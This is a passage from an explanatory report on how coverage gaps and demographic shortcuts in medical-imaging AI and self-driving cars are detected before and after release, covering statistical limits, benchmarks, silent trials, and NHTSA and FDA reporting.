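The best evidence for demographic shortcuts comes from a much larger experiment. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, 2024) trained 3,456 models on the Boston collection, covering four labels and six training methods. The more a model's features revealed about patients' age, race or sex, the more its rate of missed disease tended to differ between groups. The correlation was 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs, and 0.82 for age and the label "no finding". The researchers acknowledge that a correlation can't prove the models used this information, but it is what one would expect if they did.

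Some of the training methods gave more weight to neglected groups or discouraged features that reveal group membership. In Boston, these methods could close the gaps, including a 20-point age gap in missed cases of enlarged heart, with little loss of overall accuracy. Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from elsewhere. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere too, but the same often wasn't true of fairness. In five of 16 combinations of label and patient characteristic, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere.

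They also followed one model in the other direction, from Stanford to Boston. At Stanford, it wrongly cleared sick men and sick women at almost the same rate. In Boston, that rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

The training data had not changed, so the number of women in it can't explain the new gap by itself. The patients, labels and imaging all differed. "No finding" applies to 40% of the Boston images but only 10% of the Stanford ones, so even the same label covers a different mix of people. This could still be a less visible coverage gap, if Boston's women had illnesses or types of image that were rare among Stanford's.

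Yang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing a model before using it at a new hospital. Across 42 combinations of dataset, label and patient characteristic, models whose features contained the least demographic information were fairer at the new site, on average, than models chosen for having the smallest fairness gap at the original one. That supports the shortcut explanation, since a shortcut may do no visible harm at one hospital and then fail at another.

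### Small children and blinding sun

Driving systems have harder physical limits. A 1.7-metre adult 40 metres from a camera appears as tall in the image as a 1.1-metre child at 26 metres. If a detector needs a person to be a certain height in pixels, a car at 50 km/h will detect the child about a second later than the adult, even if its training data contained equal numbers of both. Training on more children might reduce the number of pixels the detector needs, but at some distance the image no longer contains enough detail to distinguish a child from a post. A sharper camera would extend that distance. The stricter test suggested earlier, which compares children and adults who appear equally tall in the image, would help separate the effect of size from that of having too few children in the training data.

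Direct sun can destroy the information a system needs to detect a pedestrian. A camera pixel records brightness only up to a maximum. When glare pushes a whole patch of the image to that maximum, a pedestrian and the road behind her produce identical values, and no amount of training can teach a system to tell them apart in that image. Milder glare leaves faint outlines, which a system could learn to use if its training data had enough examples. Models can detect race in X-rays where human reviewers can't, so a reviewer's failure to see the pedestrian doesn't prove that the information is gone. A better check is to train the system on increasing numbers of glare scenes and see whether the miss rate levels off.

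Some driving failures happen even when the car recognizes what is around it. If a car detects a stopped school bus but prioritizes getting out of the bus's way, as Waymo described, training it on more pictures of buses won't make it wait.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

For a diagnostic tool, the experiment would start with a test set labelled from CT scans, biopsies or later diagnoses instead of by software that reads reports. Patients should be matched across groups by age, disease, severity and equipment. If the gap disappears, the earlier test compared different kinds of patients. If the model still ranks patients equally well within each group but makes different errors across groups, the gap comes from the threshold.

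A remaining gap in ranking would call for changes to the training data, one at a time:

- Increase the number of patients from the affected group, with the disease rate and the quality of the labels unchanged. A shrinking gap indicates scarcity.
- Keep the numbers fixed and have experts relabel the images. An improvement indicates bad labels.
- Keep the numbers fixed and change how strongly group membership predicts disease. If the gap follows, the model is using a shortcut.

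*Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* applied the last of these designs to photoacoustic imaging, which builds images from sound produced by pulses of light. The researchers trained models on data in which the disease rate was equal in both sexes, two or five times as high in men, or zero in women. They attribute the sex bias to shortcut learning, though the test pool had only 40 cases.

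If none of these changes helps, the remaining possible causes are harder cases, an unsuitable type of model and the limits of the sensor. Recording the same patients with a better scanner would test whether the sensor is the cause. For driving, researchers could film child and adult dummies with two cameras of different resolution, at matched heights in pixels, and retrain the detector with increasing numbers of children in the training data.

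Such tests need many more people than most collections contain. Lotfinia and colleagues had only 552 Hispanic test patients. Their typical Boston test could detect racial gaps in ranking as small as about 0.08, and detecting gaps half that size would have required roughly four times as many patients in each group. Outside researchers can build the test set, but usually only the developer of a commercial product can change its training data and retrain the model.

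## How can a gap be found before release?

Developers can find a gap before release if their test data include enough of the affected cases and someone examines those cases separately. For rarer cases, they can usually only put an upper limit on the failure rate or estimate how much they haven't seen.

### A small group inside a large test

Suppose a developer tests a skin cancer tool on 1,000 patients, 250 of whom have cancer. The tool catches 225 of the 250 cases, so its sensitivity is 90%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result, is about 86% to 93%. But only 20 of the patients have dark skin, and five of those 20 have cancer. The tool catches four of the five cases, so its sensitivity on dark skin is 80%, with an interval of roughly 28% to 99%.

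The interval is so wide because a poor tool can do well on five patients by chance. A tool that catches only 30% of cancers on dark skin would catch at least four out of five about 3% of the time. Even if the tested tool had missed all five of these cancers, its overall sensitivity would have fallen only from 90% to 88.4%.

Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points either way requires about 246 cancer cases in the group. At the proportions in this example, the developer would have to test about 49,000 patients to find that many cases on dark skin. Deliberately recruiting patients with dark skin is far cheaper, but a developer can only do this for groups it has thought of.

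### The rule of three and 275 million miles

A test with no failures at all still leaves room for a fairly high failure rate. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three is named for the 3 in its formula, which comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, almost exactly −3. A car that waits correctly for 300 stopped school buses in a row could still fail at up to 1% of them. A fleet that meets 5,000 such buses a week could then illegally pass up to 50 of them.

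*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applies this reasoning to traffic deaths. In 2013, US traffic accidents killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car's rate is no higher, its makers would need about 275 million miles without a death, which is the number of miles n at which 3/n falls to the 2013 rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

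Showing that self-driving cars match the human death rate takes the fewest miles if the cars kill no one. If they killed people at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 people would die. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

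Fleets have since grown. In late 2025 Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week, and at that rate 275 million miles would take under three years. But those cars were already in public service, so their driving was not a test before release. Software updates also change the system, and it is debatable how far miles driven with an old version count as evidence for a new one.

The bigger problem for finding coverage gaps is that difficult scenes are rare. At the 0.03% rate found in Waymo's logs, 275 million miles would include only about 80,000 difficult miles. A car could drive that distance without killing anyone and still have a serious weakness in floods or roadworks.

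### Estimating what nobody has seen

A log of what a car has met also holds some information about what it has not met. Suppose the log has 10,000 encounters sorted by type, and 120 types appear exactly once. Take any encounter out of the log and check whether its type appears among the other 9,999. For 120 encounters it doesn't, so 1.2% of the log would have been new to a car that had seen all the rest. This suggests that about 1.2% of future encounters will also be of a new type:

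share of future encounters of unseen types ≈ types seen exactly once / all encounters

Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate, after the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) analyses its error. With 10,000 encounters and the least favourable mix of types, the typical error is about 0.8 percentage points, which is large compared with an estimate of 1.2%. For most mixes it should be smaller. If the estimate is right, a car with 50 encounters a day would meet something new every day or two. Most new things are probably harmless, but the estimate doesn't show which ones are dangerous.

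The method assumes that encounters are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, which no longer holds when the car moves to another city. If the log comes from Phoenix, the 1.2% applies only to Phoenix. In Boston, which has snowploughs and trams, the share of new types could be several times higher, and there would be no sign of this in the Phoenix log. Repeated sightings distort the estimate even within one city. A test car that passes the same burst water main ten times in a day records ten sightings instead of one, which lowers the estimate.

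The answer also depends on how narrow the types are. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the idea from types never seen to types with too few examples to learn from. They sorted 1,533 five-second recordings from body-worn motion sensors by activity, which gave 14 types. Dividing these by the sensor's tilt gave 44 types, and dividing them again by intensity of movement gave 78. The share of cases in poorly covered types rose with each division, although the recordings stayed the same. With even finer categories, about 95% of cases belonged to types with fewer than five examples.

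Pal and colleagues found the same 95% in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and they take the match as a sign that the problem is general. A simpler explanation is that both datasets are small and have many categories, since 275 admissions can supply five examples each for at most 55 diagnoses. Their calculations also set each type's probability equal to its share of the data, which gives types missing from the data a probability of zero. The results therefore leave out the cases that the Good-Turing estimate is for. The 1,533 recordings are also far from independent, because they overlap and come from only two people.

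### Scenario catalogues

Developers can look for gaps by listing the situations a car should handle and counting how often each appears in their logs. Counting by hand is slow because a person needs 10 to 15 minutes to label one short scene. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues at Stanford and the self-driving company Nuro automated the counting in *SCOUT* (2025).

SCOUT is a model that labels driving scenes by type of conflict, such as a vehicle turning across another's path. It covers 68 types from a catalogue produced by a US study that put recording equipment in ordinary drivers' cars. SCOUT's developers first trained a large vision-language model on 10,000 labelled scenes, then used it to label 80,000 more. From those labels they trained SCOUT, which is much smaller and works from features that a car's perception software has already computed. SCOUT takes about 7 seconds per scene and has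 an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 69 seconds and 0.84 for the large model.

Those scores measure agreement with the first 10,000 labels, which came mostly from an automated tool designed by experts, so they may overstate SCOUT's accuracy. False detections matter more than misses here because they can hide a gap. Suppose a type of conflict occurs in 10 of 90,000 scenes, and the model wrongly reports it in 0.1% of the others. The count would be about 100, so a nearly empty category would look reasonably well covered.

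A catalogue can't be used to find gaps in situations it doesn't list. SCOUT leaves out the single-vehicle incidents in its source catalogue, so a car driving alone into floodwater would probably not count as any of its 68 types. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes a broader scheme that crosses 21 driving behaviours with the conditions in a vehicle's ODD, and suggests checking fleet logs against it. But the number of combinations grows quickly. With five kinds of weather, four of lighting and ten of road, 21 behaviours make 4,200 combinations, many of which will have few examples or none. Even many logged examples of a combination show only that the car has met that situation, not that it handled it well.

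### ISO 21448

The international standard ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system can't handle the situation. It sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. Its main aim is to reduce the number of scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes the usual steps. Developers define the ODD and look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a half-hidden pedestrian, that might expose a weakness. They turn these conditions into concrete test scenarios and decide what counts as a pass. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that they must also show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios meets a stated criterion,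 and plan how to monitor the system in use.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) gives an example of a scenario changing category. A simulator runs navigation software through computer-generated layouts with features such as clutter and narrow passages. A layout that makes the software breach a safety limit becomes a known unsafe scenario. Engineers then work on a fix that would make it a known safe one.

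Each discovery leaves one fewer unknown scenario, but the developers still don't know how many remain. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if the long tail of rare scenarios is heavy enough, finding enough of them may cost more than anyone can afford. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of dangerous event, each occurring once in 100 million miles. Together they occur once every 10,000 miles. A million miles of testing would turn up about 100 events, nearly all of different kinds, and fixing every one would remove only 1% of the danger. The Good-Turing estimate would at least reveal the problem, because almost every kind of event in the log would appear only once.

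### Simulation

Simulation makes rare events easy to repeat. Engineers can run thousands of versions of a child stepping out from behind a parked car, changing her speed or the light each time, without risk to anyone. But they can test only what the simulator can produce. If its pedestrians always use crosswalks, the tests will not expose the flaw behind the Uber crash in Tempe.

Simulated sensor data are another weak point. According to *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, images from the widely used simulator CARLA differ greatly from real ones, and newer methods that render more realistic scenes are expensive and prone to visual errors. If a simulator draws reflective strips as plain grey cloth, the cars that hit the dummy on the IIHS track could pass the simulated test.

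### Long-tail test sets

Two test sets from 2026 use recordings of real, difficult driving instead. The paper on reasoning models introduces one of them, KITScenes LongTail, which has 1,000 scenarios recorded over two years, including roadworks, accidents, bad weather and overtaking at high speed. For each scenario, a model plans a path and gets 10 points for driving like the expert, 7 for the right path at the wrong speed, 4 for a reasonable path that ignores the route instruction, 1 for leaving the road and 0 for a crash. Scores in the top three categories drop by up to two points if the ride is uncomfortable.

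*nuReasoning* scores planned paths out of 100. The whole score drops if the car is at fault in a collision or leaves the drivable area. Half of the remaining points depend on how closely the path matches the human driver's.

| Model | KITScenes LongTail (out of 10) | nuReasoning (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| nuVLA, full version | – | 73.09 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | – |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 50.45 |
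| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.18 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.05 | – |
| UniAD | 3.29 | 55.65 |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 59.05 |

Alpamayo 1.5 beats UniAD and AutoVLA on KITScenes, which none of the three had trained on. It loses to both on nuReasoning, whose clips UniAD and AutoVLA had trained on and Alpamayo 1.5 had not. The two tests use different scoring, but training on similar scenes also seems to matter a great deal, so a high score is weak evidence of how a model will perform on scenes of a different kind.

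The low scores are less alarming than they look. On KITScenes, even the expert's own driving scores only 5.93 when it is reduced to simple steering and acceleration commands and replayed. A typical model plans a safe path but ignores the route instruction. On nuReasoning, nuVLA scores 96.25 for avoiding at-fault collisions and 62.18 for resembling the human driver. Neither test covers the software in Waymo's or Tesla's cars.

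Both tests are open-loop, meaning that other road users don't react to the model's plan. The tests therefore can't find a weakness that appears only when another driver responds or when the car has to recover from its own mistake. In a check, the KITScenes score had a correlation of 0.59 with results from full simulation, so it accounted for only about a third of the variation in them.

A model's description of how it would drive can't replace a test of its driving. In 50% to 97% of the KITScenes scenarios, depending on the model, at least one described action differed from the planned path. For most models, the description was usually better than the path.

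The way researchers choose clips can also create gaps. For nuReasoning, an AI model rated the difficulty of each clip from the front camera, and human experts reviewed only clips rated 5 or more out of 10, so they would probably never have seen a hazard that the model failed to recognise. The event in each clip also had to change how the recorded car behaved, which would exclude a danger that its driver never noticed. All the clips come from a few US cities.

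### Subgroup audits and testing elsewhere

The standard check for diagnostic tools is a subgroup audit, which is how most of the gaps between patients described earlier were found. Audits are less reliable when a subgroup has few patients, and they can only use information that somebody recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* notes that audits miss failures caused by properties of the image that never enter the clinical record. A badly adjusted scanner could cause such failures.

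External validation can catch that kind of problem, because another hospital has different scanners, staff and patients. But it can't find a gap that both hospitals share. If neither treats children, the tool could fail on every child and still pass at both. And if accuracy drops at the second hospital, the cause may be hard to identify because so much differs between the two.

### Searching for groups that nobody labelled

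Slice discovery looks for groups of errors without using patient records. The software runs the model on a set of labelled images and collects the internal features the model computes for each one. It then searches for clusters of images with similar features and a high error rate. A person looks through each cluster and tries to work out what its images have in common.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) tried this on chest X-rays. The method rediscovered the chest drain shortcut for collapsed lungs and suggested a new one, in which the cables of a heart monitor help a model recognise atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The paper also offers an explanation for a performance gap between men and women that others had attributed to anatomy. Among patients with a collapsed lung, chest drains are more common in one sex, so a model that relies on drains will do better for that sex. The evidence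 is uncertain, because two sets of drain labels for the same image collection disagree considerably about how many of these patients had a drain.

In the CheXpert X-ray collection, *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) found one high-error group among sick patients, in which all the sampled images were frontal views, and another among healthy patients, in which all were taken from the left side. An audit by view could have found the same pattern, but only if someone had thought to run it.

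Clustering can also miss gaps. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* points out that training teaches a model to ignore variations that seem irrelevant to the diagnosis. If the model's features no longer register differences in image sharpness, clustering them can't separate sharp images from blurred ones, even if the blur causes errors. A person also has to recognise what the images in a cluster have in common, which may be impossible if the pattern is too subtle to see. A group with no images in the test collection can't form a cluster.

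Some clusters will have high error rates by chance. If a model is wrong on 10% of images and the software sorts 4,000 images into 200 random clusters of 20, about nine clusters will have an error rate of 25% or more. Developers therefore need to check each suspected weakness on new images of the same kind.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a tool runs on real patients' data as they arrive, but the doctors treating them don't see its output. This tests the tool on the clinic's own patients, equipment and file formats before it can affect anyone's care. An NHS evaluation described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* began with a silent trial, and staff reviewed the results afterwards.

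*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which ones had an obstruction that would need surgery. Its area under the curve was 0.90 on held-out images from the original collection, but fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, in a silent trial of 523 kidneys from August to December 2020. In the trial, the model flagged every kidney as obstructed, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero.

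The main cause of the low score was the file format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before running the model, the score rose to 0.85. The team had first suspected a change in the patients, because the infants in the trial were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61, and the affected kidney was more often the right one. But giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the score only to 0.51, so collecting more images of young infants would not have fixed the main problem. The team then retrained the model on both sets of data, and it scored 0.91 in a second silent trial.

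Kwong and colleagues also audited the final model by subgroup and reported a sensitivity of 100% for girls, with a confidence interval of 100% to 100%. But the second trial included only six scans of obstructed kidneys in girls. Six successes out of six are compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%, even if all six scans came from different girls. For infants with swelling in both kidneys, the 100% rests on a single obstructed case. The impossibly narrow intervals probably come from resampling the same cases, because if the model detected all of them, every resample also gives 100%. Kwong and colleagues take these figures as support for the model's safety, but the figures provide very little support for the smallest groups.

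A silent trial can measure how many cases a tool misses only if somebody later establishes who was ill. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery, so if the model flagged an obstruction that the doctors overlooked, it would count as a false alarm. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published between 2015 and 2025, and few reported checking the tool's output against what clinicians established about the patients on site. These trials have no formal guidelines, but Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* describes an international project, CANAIRI, that is developing some.

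A silent trial also cannot find a gap that arises from how doctors use the tool. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* treats silent trials as a way to check local accuracy, subgroup performance and the number of alerts, and leaves the effect on patients to later studies. In Groh and colleagues' experiment, an AI system that was about equally accurate on light and dark skin, and so would have passed a silent trial, still widened the gap in primary care doctors' diagnostic accuracy between light and dark skin.

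## How do failures come to light after release, and what goes unrecorded?

US regulators learn about most serious crashes and device injuries from reports that companies have to file. Failures that hurt nobody at the time can easily go unreported. Driving through a closed lane without hitting anything doesn't count as a crash, and when a tool wrongly clears a patient who has cancer, there is usually no sign of the mistake until symptoms appear. Some unreported driving failures come to light through camera footage, police or bystanders, but few outsiders see a diagnostic tool make a mistake.

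### Who has to report what

Since 2021, NHTSA has collected crash reports under its Standing General Order, which legally requires a list of named companies to submit them. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, and covers self-driving vehicles and driver assistance systems that can steer and control speed at the same time. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't leave out a crash because the software handed back control at the last moment. Companies can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each late or false report, up to a maximum of about $139 million.

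Device makers report to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes MAUDE's rules.

| | Crash reports to NHTSA | Device reports to the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Listed manufacturers and operators | Manufacturers, importers and facilities that use devices, such as hospitals |
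| What counts | A physical impact with actual or alleged damage, injury or death | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again |
| Deadline | Five days for severe crashes; monthly for lesser damage, self-driving vehicles only | Usually 30 days; five if preventing substantial harm requires action |
| What the public sees | Most of the form | The reports, minus trade secrets |

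A crash counts as severe if someone dies or goes to hospital, if an air bag deploys, or if any vehicle involved strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. A crash involving a self-driving vehicle also counts as severe if a vehicle is towed away. The monthly reports cover crashes that cause more than $1,000 in damage, and those that cause less if the self-driving vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

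The June 2025 amendment "significantly eases some of the reporting obligations", according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Companies now have five days, rather than one, to report some crashes. They no longer need to report a driver assistance crash that ends only in a tow.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three entries in crash reports confidential: the software version, the written narrative, and whether the car was within its operational design domain (ODD). An outsider looking for a coverage gap would most want these entries, because without them it is hard to tell whether a crash happened in conditions the system was designed for, or whether a later version had the same problem. Some published entries have also been wrong. NHTSA says companies have reported self-driving systems as driver assistance, and vice versa.

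Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* says that NHTSA planned to propose a permanent version of the order in November 2025 because the order would expire in April 2026. However, the order's own text says it lasts three years from April 2025. The 2026 date may refer to the separate federal approval that NHTSA needs to collect the information, which it was seeking to extend in 2026. It is unclear whether NHTSA has proposed the permanent rule.

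### Failures without a crash

Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses and entered closed freeway lanes without any reported collision, so crash reports could have left out both problems even if they were complete and on time. Bus cameras, a local television station and the police helped reveal them.

According to the order, NHTSA will consider incidents without a crash and may open investigations based on them. But somebody has to notice the incident and tell the agency, so the public record depends heavily on where the observers are.

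Regulators have started to pay more attention to this kind of failure. In July 2026 the US Department of Transportation urged developers to stop driverless cars from getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. A car can badly delay an ambulance without touching it. The same month, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* reported that the government was working on safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

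### Tesla's incomplete crash records

Even for crashes, a company can report only what it knows about. A robotaxi operator runs its own fleet and will usually find out when a car is damaged. Tesla's customers own their cars, so the company relies much more on data the cars transmit and on what customers tell it.

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting after finding reports that arrived several months or more after the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem, according to Claims Journal (2025). NHTSA's follow-up letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), lists 123 reports with potentially concerning delays. One is about a crash in the investigation into Tesla's performance in glare, fog and dust.

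In the letter, NHTSA also asked about crashes that may never have been reported to it. The agency had received allegations that customers told Tesla about crashes with Autopilot or FSD switched on, and that Tesla may not have reported them. It also asked whether faulty communication modules in the cars had kept crash data from reaching the company. Tesla's answers were due on November 6, 2025, and it is unclear how the audit ended.

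The visibility investigation added to these doubts. In March 2026 NHTSA wrote that Tesla had described "internal data and labeling limitations" that prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that happened with FSD on. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period the agency examined. The labels seem to be those on Tesla's crash records, which would make this a separate problem from mislabelled training data.

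Under-reporting makes a system look safer than it is. If a company identifies only 60 of every 100 crashes, its crash rate will appear 40% lower than the true rate. The missed crashes may also differ from the rest. For instance, a light impact with a pedestrian might not set off an air bag, and an automatic system could miss it more easily than a collision with a truck.

The crash reports were still useful, since they prompted the visibility investigation. NHTSA identified nine crashes, seven through these reports or the media and two through Tesla. It identified none through complaints from car owners.

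### What MAUDE holds about AI devices

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. They write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their table doesn't support the 98% figure, because the four most-reported product types make up only 82%. The reports are still highly concentrated, with two products accounting for 594 of the 943.

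The larger of these, with 319 reports, is a laboratory system that identifies microbes in patient samples by comparing test results with known profiles. Most of the reports are of misidentified microbes, and Babic and colleagues think many of the errors stem from limits in the system's library of profiles. This is about as close as the database comes to documenting a coverage gap, though the gap is in a reference library and not necessarily in training data. The second product is a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. Many of its reports describe user errors, such as using expired test strips.

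Companies classed 91% of the 943 reports as malfunctions. They classed two as deaths, but nothing in either report suggests that the device was responsible. A product may have a high count because its maker is more careful about reporting or because many more people use it, so the count alone doesn't prove that the product is bad.

The reports also lack basic facts. All 943 omit where the event happened, 32% omit the date and 30% omit the reporter's occupation. For other devices, 22% of reports omit the date and 13% omit the occupation. Missing locations make coverage gaps harder to find. If a tool fails on one type of scanner, errors might cluster at the hospitals that use it, but nobody could see that cluster in these reports.

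Companies' reporting of adverse events seems to have become worse for medical devices in general. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study that found an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events. The researchers say the FDA let some companies send in "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed" information.

### Reuters' count of reported harms

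A Reuters investigation, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of 1,357 AI devices. Only 115 of them, about 8%, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. The remaining reports might concern a broken cable or an AI error that the reporter didn't recognise as one.

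The investigation's main example is TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before its maker added AI, and at least 100 in the about four years since. At least ten people were injured in that later period. Two patients who had strokes are suing. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury, and that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

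The rise in reports is a good reason to investigate, but it can't show whether the update made TruDi less safe. Reuters doesn't say how often surgeons used TruDi before and after the update. If they used it ten times as often afterward, the rate of reports per operation would have hardly changed. Publicity can also encourage people to report, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

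Reports about diagnostic products have the same weakness. At least 16 claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the other reports to the way data was displayed or to user confusion. It declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case, so outsiders can't check its count.

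### Recalls

Recalls are firmer evidence than reports, because a company has accepted that something needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found more recalls among devices with no reported clinical validation. According to Reuters, the study linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices that the FDA authorised under similar rules.

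*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found recalls for 5.8% of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023 and adverse event reports for 5.2%. It describes both rates as lower than those for comparable devices without AI. Recalls of AI devices could therefore be rarer overall even if they happen sooner. The low rate of adverse event reports might also mean that people are less likely to notice software mistakes.

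The most detailed study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, typically about 15 months after authorisation. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% for those without one and 7.2% where this was unclear from the public documents.

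When Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences, missing information about a study was associated with about a 39% higher risk of recall, with a margin of error from a 16% reduction to a 252% increase. This is weaker evidence for testing devices on patients than the unadjusted comparison, which suggests that testing cuts the risk by two thirds. Whether a product included hardware was a much stronger predictor of recall. Manufacturers recalled 12% of products that combine software with a device and 2% of those that are software alone, so many recalls may have little to do with what the AI learned.

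More worryingly, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in MAUDE and no matching safety notice from regulators in 18 European countries. The researchers searched by product and company name, so they may have missed some matches. Where no report existed, the manufacturers must have learned of the faults some other way, perhaps from their own testing or from complaints that didn't meet the threshold for a report.

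### Why a missed diagnosis is harder to notice than a crash

A crash happens at a known time and place, usually leaves damage, and often has witnesses. The car may also have recorded video and the software's decisions. But when a diagnostic tool misses a tumour, the disease may take months or years to cause symptoms. By then the patient may be at another hospital, where the doctors don't know that software helped to read the earlier scan. Unless the first hospital kept the tool's output and recorded which version produced it, nobody can establish what the tool contributed.

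Babic and colleagues describe a case from 2019. A patient had a negative result from HeartFlow's heart analysis, later developed serious chest pain, and had a CT scan that showed the first result was a false negative. The company investigated and blamed a human analyst's mistake, not the software. The case is unusually well documented, but the error was discovered only because the patient got worse, and the company itself decided what part its product had played.

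A diagnostic tool's false alarms are easier to find than its misses. A hospital orders more tests for the patients the tool flags, and those tests show which alarms were wrong. The patients it clears often get no further tests, so a hospital can build a detailed record of false alarms while learning almost nothing about misses, which are usually the more dangerous error.

Some errors can't be identified from a single patient. If a tool gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and she turns out not to have it, the tool may still be working correctly, because one in five such patients shouldn't have the disease. But its estimates are too high if it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 are sick. MAUDE collects reports about individual events, and an error like this may not cause an injury that would trigger one. Doctors who find a tool useless may also start ignoring it without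 telling the manufacturer.

### Would a pattern by age, race or skin tone show up?

Failure reports probably don't show whether some groups are harmed more than others, for either self-driving cars or medical diagnostic tools. The text of NHTSA's crash-reporting order lists fields for details such as the severity of the crash and the car's movement beforehand, but none for the age, race or skin tone of a person struck. Pedestrians, wheelchair users and motorcyclists all fall under the same category that triggers a report. A narrative might mention that the pedestrian was a child, if the company hasn't asked to withhold it, and police records may give an age. Researchers would have to match these case by case to find out whether cars hit children more often than children's exposure to them would predict.

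Babic and colleagues conclude that existing MAUDE reports can't show how a device's error rates differ by age, sex or race. Recording every patient's details would help but wouldn't be enough. Suppose a skin cancer tool misses 90 of 900 cancers on light skin (10%) and 30 of 100 on dark skin (30%). If hospitals report one in ten misses from each group, the database will have nine reports about patients with light skin and three about patients with dark skin, so the tool will seem to perform worse on light skin. Finding that its error rate is actually higher on dark skin also requires knowing the number of cancers in each group.

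### Monitoring by fleets and hospitals

Companies that run fleets can count both failures and successes, and these counts can inform an investigation, as with Tesla's Smart Summon, which lets an owner move a parked car with a phone app. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* reports that NHTSA closed its inquiry in April 2026 after 159 incidents, all with minor damage, in "millions of sessions", and judged that six software updates had dealt with the problem. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) gives a lower count of about 100 crashes, with no injuries.

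Even two million sessions would put the rate at about one incident in 12,500. This estimate depends on Tesla having identified the incidents, and its other records give reason to doubt that it did. The Standing General Order would not require Tesla to report most of these bumps, because the monthly damage reports apply only to self-driving vehicles.

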